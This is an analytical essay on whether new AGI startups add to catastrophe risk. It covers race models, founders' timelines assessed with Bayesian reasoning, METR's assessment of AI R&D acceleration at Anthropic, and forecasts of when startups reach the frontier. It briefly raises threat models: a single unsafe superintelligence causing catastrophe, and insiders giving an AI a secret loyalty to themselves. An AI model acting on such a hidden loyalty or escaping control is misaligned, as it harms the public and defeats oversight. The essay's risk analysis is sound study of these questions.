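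Estimates of the danger vary widely. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Albergotti cites a late-2023 survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent. He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain of extinction, can't be disproved. Raising the chance of extinction from 5 to 6 per cent would be terrible, so the case against new companies doesn't depend on such certainty. But it does assume that alignment methods will arrive too late, and the labs have conceded only that they don't have them now.

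### Safety and speed in a race

Companies under competitive pressure do cut corners, and it doesn't always ruin them. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to two companies that are still giants: Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. AI developers say they feel the same pressure. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Zvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

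*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a game in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

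A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, dropping every precaution adds just one point to a score that depends mostly on ability. If *µ* is 1, doing so can bring the weakest team level with the strongest.

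Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has added a risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

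*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

With *n* teams, the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* is at least *en*. When *e* and *µ* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. With *D* = *en* − *e* + 1, a team chooses *s* = *x*/*D*, up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)*D*) when *µ* is below *D*, and *D*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up, and *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. The formulas give these results:

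| What teams know | *µ* | *e* | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own | 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 44% |
| Only their own | 4 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 4.0% |

Extra teams reduce the risk only in the last row, where each team knows only its own capability. There, a larger field makes a team of any given capability take less care, but it also makes the winner more likely to be highly capable and so to have little need to gamble on safety. The second effect outweighs the first when capability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once *µ* passes about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 per cent. In the other two cases, extra teams never reduce the risk. When capabilities are public, extra teams tend to shrink the leader's lead.

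Enmity between teams raises the risk in every version of the model, which is a problem for companies founded in protest against another lab. A founder who leaves a lab because he doesn't trust its leaders with superintelligence thinks their success would be worth less than his own, and the model's enmity parameter, *e*, measures that difference.

### Companies far behind the leaders

Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability at random from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to win as any other team. That assumption doesn't fit most neolabs. FutureSearch expects three of the six it studied to reach the frontier only in the mid to late 2030s. If capabilities are public, the leader decides how many precautions to take based on the runner-up's capability, so a company in ninth place doesn't affect that decision. Dropping all precautions also adds at most one point to a team's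 score, so a team more than one point behind the leader can't win by being reckless. On these assumptions, a startup that everyone knows to be far behind is nearly harmless.

A startup that trails the leaders is less harmless if it is secretive. SSI has published no models, and the rumours about its work last August show how little outsiders can rule out. Leaders that can't see a rival's capability have to guess it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can exceed what anyone knows how to make safe. When the firms are tied, both pause if they are only a little above the safe level, but race if they are far above it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds such restraint harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A secretive startup with an unusual design could therefore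 affect the leaders long before it catches up.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits a race that ends when one company builds superintelligence. It fits less well if the company in fifth place can build something dangerous a year later, because careless laggards would then add risk even if they didn't change how other companies behave.

Gan makes that change and adds time to the model. In it, labs divide their computing between research and other uses, safety knowledge grows month by month, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. A lab that hurries gets the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only its own share of the losses. In Gan's example, three racing labs go from automating programming to surpassing every human expert in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule on research, this would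 take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. If the industry's total hazard at a given level of research stays the same, adding labs makes each lab race harder. If each lab brings its own hazard instead, labs may slow down somewhat as others join, but in Gan's examples the total risk still rises.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of competition to the assumed speed. The labs in the model are also equals, which again describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than a startup with 43 employees.

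In this model, delay helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the added months to outweigh the longer exposure to dangerous systems. Otherwise it makes things worse. Sarah Kreps gives another reason to doubt the value of delay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that a long, ambiguous wait for AGI increases the risk that states miscalculate. Her argument is about states, though, and gives little reason to want more companies. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that rapid development is already making developers cut corners.

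### Whether safety labs feed the race

Some safety researchers blame their own movement for the race to build AGI. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), participants named support for the leading AGI companies among the movement's most common mistakes, although there was no consensus. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios. Anthropic grew out of a dispute over safety at OpenAI, and its commercial success now encourages investors to fund the next group of researchers who leave to start a company.

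It is harder to say how much of this talent and money is new to the race. Silver and Dean were already building advanced AI at Google, so a leading company lost their expertise when they left. Neolabs may also buy chips that OpenAI would have bought. A startup that only moves resources from leading companies to one further behind could slow the leaders down.

But in a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Gan cites, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. Neolabs have also probably raised some money that would not have gone to the established labs. The claim that safety labs enlarge the race is plausible for a company like Anthropic, which reached the frontier and attracted a great deal of new money, but it is close to a guess for a small startup full of former Google researchers.

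### If the race exists anyway

The most common reply is that one more company makes little difference because the labs are already racing. The model supports this when there are already many teams. If teams know nothing about capabilities and *e* and *µ* are both 1, a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, but a ninth raises it only from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. The field is crowded, and most of today's newcomers are weak.

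A difference of 1.4 percentage points is still enormous when the outcome is extinction, so the reply works only if a new company's effect on the risk is practically zero. Even then, it shows only that founding the company does no harm, and the founder still needs a separate argument that it does good.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives the same reply about countries, saying America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Even if he is right, existing American labs could keep going without more competitors at home.

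Yudkowsky and Soares say that a company that feels forced to race should beg world leaders to end the race. Some neolab researchers have taken a smaller step by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Sutskever signed it, as Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development*, and so did John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

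### Setting norms and informing law

*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, an essay critical of the labs, grants that building AGI is more reasonable for a developer who thinks a less careful one would otherwise build it first. Such a developer might also lead the others to act more responsibly. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may also prefer safer products, if they can tell which ones are safer. On this view, a new company does draw people into the race, but its influence makes up for it.

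There is some evidence for such influence. Even Yudkowsky and Soares credit Anthropic with pioneering voluntary safety commitments, though they add that it has changed them at the last minute. Pachocki wants commitments like Anthropic's and OpenAI's to become widely mandatory. He also says that progress on alignment has usually been closely linked to general progress in AI. For example, OpenAI could learn to monitor written reasoning only once it had models that reasoned in writing. A safety group without strong models would probably have learned to do this later.

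All these examples come from companies at or near the frontier. SSI can hardly set a norm with research that nobody outside the company has seen. Thinking Machines has done better by publishing its tests of models trained to comply with harmful requests. Other developers can copy those tests even if Thinking Machines never has a leading model. Restraint spreads less easily. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit depends on a rule that binds every lab.

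Companies that advise lawmakers have interests of their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests. Yudkowsky and Soares welcome his openness about the danger but call it disingenuous of him to compare AI to cars and aeroplanes when he puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Lawmakers can get some of the technical advice they need from researchers who aren't trying to build superintelligence.

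### Several methods instead of one

Silver, LeCun and Sutskever all think that language models are the wrong route to superintelligence, or at least an incomplete one. If the established labs have chosen a design that nobody can align, it seems wise to have somebody working on another. The premise that nobody can do alignment yet may be true only of the designs people have tried.

Whether trying several designs helps depends on what happens after one succeeds. Suppose five companies each build a superintelligence by a different method, and each method has an independent 80 per cent chance of being safe. At least one will almost certainly be safe, but the chance that all five are is only 33 per cent. Five methods are therefore much better than one if a safe system can contain the others, but much worse if a single unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model,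 only the winner's system affects the outcome, so a safe method that finishes second does not help.

The benefit of having companies try different methods is greatest when they compare those methods before building anything very powerful. Researchers could then find that world models, for example, are easier to control, and the leading companies could switch to them. This requires companies to publish their methods and the leading ones to be willing to give up designs that already work. A company that keeps its method secret until it has superintelligence provides the least of this benefit.

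### More companies and the spread of power

Someone who accepts the argument about racing might still want more companies, because having only one AGI developer would create a different danger. Forethought compares a single Western AGI project with several, and argues that a single project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose its abuses, and that a few people inside it could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty to themselves. Companies that compete for customers also have to sell their systems, so more people get to use them. Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also suggests that having several projects could relieve much of the worry about centralization.

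This is the most persuasive reply for anyone who fears a dictatorship about as much as a rogue AI. But Forethought compares one project with several, and several already exist. Adding an eleventh developer changes little compared with going from one to three, which ends a monopoly. A newcomer also can't check the leaders' power until it nears the frontier, and by then it is close enough to make them hurry. If it builds a powerful model, thieves have another set of weights to steal.

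Open weights could spread power without another frontier lab. In July 2026, Microsoft organised a letter warning that relying on a handful of closed models creates "single points of failure". Willison reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, which sells chips for running models.

Gan finds that openness could end the race if every lab published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The established labs also keep their best models closed, so when Reflection or Thinking Machines publishes a discovery, the leaders can use it without sharing their own.

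## What founders' timelines are worth as evidence

The danger of founding another AGI company depends partly on how soon anyone could build AGI. Founders have thought about this more than most people, and some have seen research that outsiders haven't. But they also need investors to believe that the goal is within reach. Both their knowledge and this incentive affect how much a founder's timeline should change anyone else's estimate.

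### Who has named a date

Few neolab founders have named a date. Sutskever has given the clearest forecast. When Patel asked him how soon to expect a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result, he said "I think like 5 to 20" years. He gave no reasons or probabilities, so 5 years could be his best guess for a fast outcome or something he thinks barely possible. About 15 minutes earlier, he had said that "we don't know how to build" such a system.

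Recursive's founders are not known to have named a year for superintelligence. Silver and Sutton called the move to learning from experience "imminent", which is a forecast about methods rather than AGI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has short summaries for LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It is an anonymous website that records well-known predictions and checks them when they fall due.

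Other people often make these forecasts sound firmer or sooner than they were. The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever's New Playbook for AGI* sums up Sutskever's range as "Timelines are short", although the range extends to 2045. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of very fast progress, says that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The Ledger lists the forecast of Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as 5 to 10 years. He may have given different answers in different interviews, but anyone who reads just one of these summaries will misjudge how sure he is.

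Elon Musk names dates more freely. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes one forecast from 2024 and another from August 2026. Two weeks after the second, a user asked Musk how close his company's model Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI. IT之家 turned the exchange into a headline about Grok 5, *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has gone furthest. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he called it the beginning of the AGI era, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

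| Who | When | Wording | What it predicts | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, SSI | November 2025 | "I think like 5 to 20" | AI that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 | Patel |
| Richard Socher and Jeff Clune, Recursive | – | No date known | AI that improves itself | – | – |
| David Silver, Ineffable | 2025 | "imminent" | A shift to learning from experience | No date | Silver and Sutton |
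| Yann LeCun, now AMI Labs | 2024 | "human-level AI a decade out" (summary) | Human-level AI | About 2034 | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | "AGI in 5–10 years" (summary) | AGI | 2030 to 2035 | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | "within the next 5 years" (summary) | AGI | By 2030 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | AI above any individual | End of 2025 | Marcus |
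| Elon Musk, xAI | August 2026 | "at a superhuman level by the end of next year" | AI that can do anything digital | End of 2027 | Marcus |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | "I think it might be about this model" | That GPT-6 Astra heralds AGI | Already here | International Business Times |

### Forecasts that have come due

Musk's 2024 forecast for 2025 failed. He has since changed both the date, to 2027, and the target, although Marcus says he only moved the date. The new forecast leaves out physical work and demands more of AI in everything else. In the 28 months between the two forecasts, Musk's estimate of the time left fell only from 20 months to 16. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on each forecast, and Musk didn't respond to either offer.

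Musk has also misjudged a competitor. In September 2025 he wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". By July 2026 he was calling Anthropic the leader in AI and admitting that he "was clearly wrong" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

By August 2026 the Ledger had settled five forecasts and counted one as correct, Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Musk's 2024 forecast, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five high-profile predictions are a poor sample, and the site uses AI models, including Musk's own Grok, to help check its verdicts. It also scores a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Altman's forecast looks early rather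 than wrong, given how much software work agents now do.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, examined how early or late forecasts were over the previous 18 months. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between 6 and 18. Nearly everyone else expected too little progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who had foreseen such progress in mathematics, in a forecast that Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

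So an outsider who trusted the average expert over the company heads would have done worse. Todd has an interest in this conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also reports his own errors. He predicted that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

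If the same delay applied to AGI, the lab heads' forecast of five years from 2025 would become 5 to 15 years, putting AGI between 2030 and 2040. This is a rough guide at best, because Todd's comparison covers 18 months and mostly concerns benchmarks and revenue, where everybody can agree on the result.

People can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, and a forecast of it can come true because somebody changes the definition. If AGI means solving intellectual problems that no person has solved, it has arrived in mathematics. If it means doing or learning most intellectual work at a human level, Brockman's claim is doubtful, because Astra failed to match a human-invented training method that had probably been in its training data. If it means learning a new job the way Sutskever's 15-year-old would, nobody has shown a system that can. An "AGI era" is vaguer still, since it could begin before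 AGI exists. Brockman's statement therefore doesn't show that the lab heads' 2025 forecasts have come true early. Each forecast would have to be tested against what the man who made it meant by AGI at the time.

### How little an expected forecast tells

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a statement should change someone's mind. It uses odds, so a 30 per cent chance becomes 3 to 7:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the statement if AGI is near ÷ probability of the statement if it is not)

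Suppose an outsider puts the chance of AGI within five years at 30 per cent, and then a founder announces that it will come within five years. Suppose also that the founder is 90 per cent likely to say this if it is true, and 80 per cent likely if it is false, because the founder still has investors to persuade and probably believes it anyway. The announcement then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which raises the outsider's estimate from 30 per cent to 32.5 per cent. If the founder were equally likely to make the forecast in either case, the estimate wouldn't change.

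If the same founder had declined to say that AGI was near, the factor would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.2 and the estimate would have fallen to 18 per cent. An admission against a founder's interest is much stronger evidence than the forecast everybody expected.

Agreement among founders is weaker evidence than it seems, because they trained at the same few labs, read the same papers and talk to the same investors. Five independent forecasts of this kind would raise the estimate to 44 per cent, but forecasts from five founders should count as closer to one independent forecast than to five.

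The 80 per cent is invented, but the true figure is probably high. A near date helps a founder raise money and recruit researchers who could earn more at an established lab. Founders are also a selected group. If 50 in every 1,000 researchers believe that AGI is five years away, most of the people who start AGI companies will come from those 50. An outsider can then learn from the founders' agreement what sort of person starts such companies, but not what researchers in general think.

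FutureSearch argues that a startup needs time to catch up, so the earliest date for AGI is not the most convenient one for a neolab. Sutskever thinks today's methods will "go some distance and then peter out" before something new takes over. He may well be right, and nothing suggests he is insincere, but SSI also makes the most sense as an investment if that happens.

Founders' forecasts still have some value. The heads of the established labs see models months before anyone else, which may be why in Todd's comparison they did better than the researchers. A neolab founder's inside knowledge is narrower and goes out of date. When Sutskever spoke to Patel, he had been out of OpenAI for 18 months, and he knew his own company's unpublished work best.

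Founders also give things up for their beliefs. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross, who knew the same research, "in some sense said yes" and left for Meta. Sutskever's refusal is better evidence of his beliefs than an interview answer would be, though it shows confidence in SSI's research more than in any timeline.

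### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

Better evidence would come from someone who can see a lab's internal data but has no company to fund. The closest example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

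METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score was growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

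Other reasonable ways of calculating this figure give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its improvement since, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was ambiguous even to METR and Anthropic's own researchers. Still, METR was free to publish conclusions that Anthropic might not like, and it did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that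 they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the Bayesian reasoning above, a finding like that deserves more weight than a founder's optimism.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that for AI progress to double in speed, research methods may have to improve much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

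Finding better methods takes researchers' labour, *L*, and computing for experiments, *C*. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, the speed of discovery is proportional to √(*LC*). With *C* fixed, Cotra's range of a two- to threefold speed-up in methods requires four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

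The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If AI had raised the total speed by a factor of only 1.4, methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour would have to rise by a factor of about three. AI with that effect would still be a remarkable tool, but it wouldn't let every researcher do ten days of work in one day.

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI, and Cotra thought the evidence already met it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

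### Forecasts built on the same assessment

Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reached a similar view on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, a level well beyond AGI.

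These are serious forecasts from people who publish their methods, but they have changed a lot in one year. In the first quarter, the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the change came from a judgement he made after a new model impressed him. He cut the length of task that an AI would have to manage to fully automate coding from three years to one. In August the group said that its method of extrapolating from task lengths had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Even the most aggressive version of its model that month gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's figures.

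An error this large justified changing the model, but it is also a reason to doubt the replacement. The group's methods still give different dates for the superhuman researcher, from February 2027 to mid-2028. Its older scenario erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75 per cent.

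Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, were all responding to METR's assessment. Treating them as three more reasons to expect superintelligence soon would mostly mean counting one set of measurements at one company several times.

### Faster models and slower institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a very different view of the next few years in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures forecast. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly it has effects. This argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet.

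In medicine, their main example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, so somebody has to work out how to speed up testing too. Radiology shows a similar gap between having a capability and doing a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, but The Ledger notes that the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17 per cent between 2014 and 2023.

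This is mainly a claim about what happens after AI becomes capable, so Kapoor and colleagues could be right about how hospitals will adopt AI even if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is correct. The claim applies least to AI research, where no regulator has to approve an experiment and a lab can give all its staff a new model overnight.

They also claim that in AI research there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate doesn't contradict this, because it concerns well-specified tasks. Both could be true if people still choose the questions while agents do nearly everything else. Research would then be much faster, but the need for human judgement would limit the speedup. A company would still need its human researchers until agents could do open-ended tasks well too.

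### What would separate these views

The most informative test is a larger version of the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in which experts rejected both papers that agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models. A good version would use perhaps twenty unpublished research questions and mix the agents' papers with human ones, so that reviewers didn't know which were which.

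If the AI Futures Project is right, by the end of 2027 agents should be writing papers that experts accept about as often as good human ones. Suppose the probability of that result is 90 per cent if the project is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong. Someone who initially gives the project a 30 per cent chance of being right should raise that estimate to 79 per cent if the agents succeed by then and lower it to less than 5 per cent if they don't. The founder's forecast in the earlier example changed the same initial estimate by 2.5 points.

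METR could help test Sutskever's and LeCun's views by measuring the pace of progress again in October 2027, preferably at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well and with fewer redactions. If progress had slowed to its rate before October 2025, while the labs were still spending heavily and hadn't chosen to slow down, that would support the idea that today's methods are nearing their limits. If the rate had doubled again, that idea would be hard to defend.

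Kapoor and colleagues' argument about institutions will take longer to test. Todd finds that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far, but almost everyone predicted this. If AI is better than top experts at nearly all office work by the end of 2027, and employment and the time it takes to approve a drug have barely changed by the end of 2029, Kapoor and colleagues will have been right about the effects. A rapid change in both would count heavily against their argument.

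Musk's latest forecast also runs to the end of 2027. Sutskever's would be too pessimistic if a system learns like a person before November 2030, but nobody can show before November 2045 that it was too optimistic.

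## Whether a new company can reach the frontier

The startups matter most for safety if one of them can reach or overtake the frontier, because its founders would then decide how to build and release one of the world's most capable systems. Anthropic and xAI each reached the frontier within about three years of starting. Today's neolabs have to catch leaders that are much bigger than OpenAI was then, and the two that have released large models are well behind.

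### Discovery with few chips

Sutskever's case for SSI rests partly on how little computing some famous discoveries needed. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build in 2012, used two graphics chips. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on 8 to 64 chips in 2017. Sutskever told Patel that 64 of those would equal about two of today's.

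Patel cited an estimate that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. If SSI made the $3 billion it had then raised last three years and spent it all on research, it would have $1 billion a year, roughly a fifth or a sixth of OpenAI's budget. If OpenAI divided that budget equally among more than six projects, SSI could spend more on a single idea than OpenAI spent on any one project.

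A small lab can make a discovery but may not be able to recognize it. Patel pointed out that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that researchers adopted it because it kept working as they gave it more computing power. Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer without the computing power that other labs have. People also remember the small experiments that led to discoveries and forget the many that didn't.

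Sutskever says computing power matters most when everyone uses the same method, so SSI needs a different and much more efficient one. It also needs to keep that method to itself for a while. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI, then a far smaller organisation, built its GPT models on it. A larger rival could just as easily build on a startup's discovery.

### Three startups that caught up

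Anthropic, founded in 2021, reached the frontier in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, which matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. By then Amazon and Google had committed up to $6 billion to it. It also had customers, and according to Axios, by November 2025 it was projecting annualised revenue of $9 billion by the end of the year and had just secured another $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic is therefore a good precedent for a startup that sells models along the way, but a poor one for SSI, which does not.

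xAI was faster. Musk founded it in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. xAI had raised more than $12 billion by the end of 2024 and had built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in a few months. But it didn't stay at the top. In November 2026 its best score was 35.5, while tenth place required 55.3, according to FutureSearch.

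DeepSeek had much less money. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer started it in 2023, and in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia chips and put the cost of the final run at under $6 million, excluding salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. Its models have stayed fairly close to the frontier since. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 points in April, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5, the leader. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, note that Chinese labs don't compete with American ones for the same talent, which gives DeepSeek an advantage over startups in San Francisco.

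These cases show that a newcomer can catch up using much the same methods as the leaders. Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. But the lead has mostly passed between companies that were already near the top.

Catching up is harder if the leaders speed up. Suppose a startup is two years of progress behind the leader and improves one and a half times as fast. It gains half a year every year and catches up in four years. If the leader then doubles its speed, as METR estimated Anthropic had done on well-specified tasks, the startup falls further behind every year. A startup can use the leaders' AI to speed up its own research, but the leaders' staff get each model first. Anthropic has also made it harder for smaller labs to train on its models'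 outputs, according to FutureSearch.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

The table gives the medians from FutureSearch's comparison of six neolabs, which uses the company's top-five test of a frontier model. The ranges in brackets run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so a range ending in "never" means at least a one in ten chance that the neolab doesn't reach the frontier.

| Company | Computing at the end of 2028, in gigawatts | First frontier model | Total raised by the end of 2028 |
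|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) | $12.5bn ($8bn to $34bn) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | $7.6bn ($3bn to $18bn) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | $8.8bn ($2bn to $25bn) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) | $4.5bn ($1.1bn to $15bn) |
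| Discovery Loop | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | $6.5bn ($0.8bn to $30bn) |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) | $2.6bn ($1bn to $9bn) |

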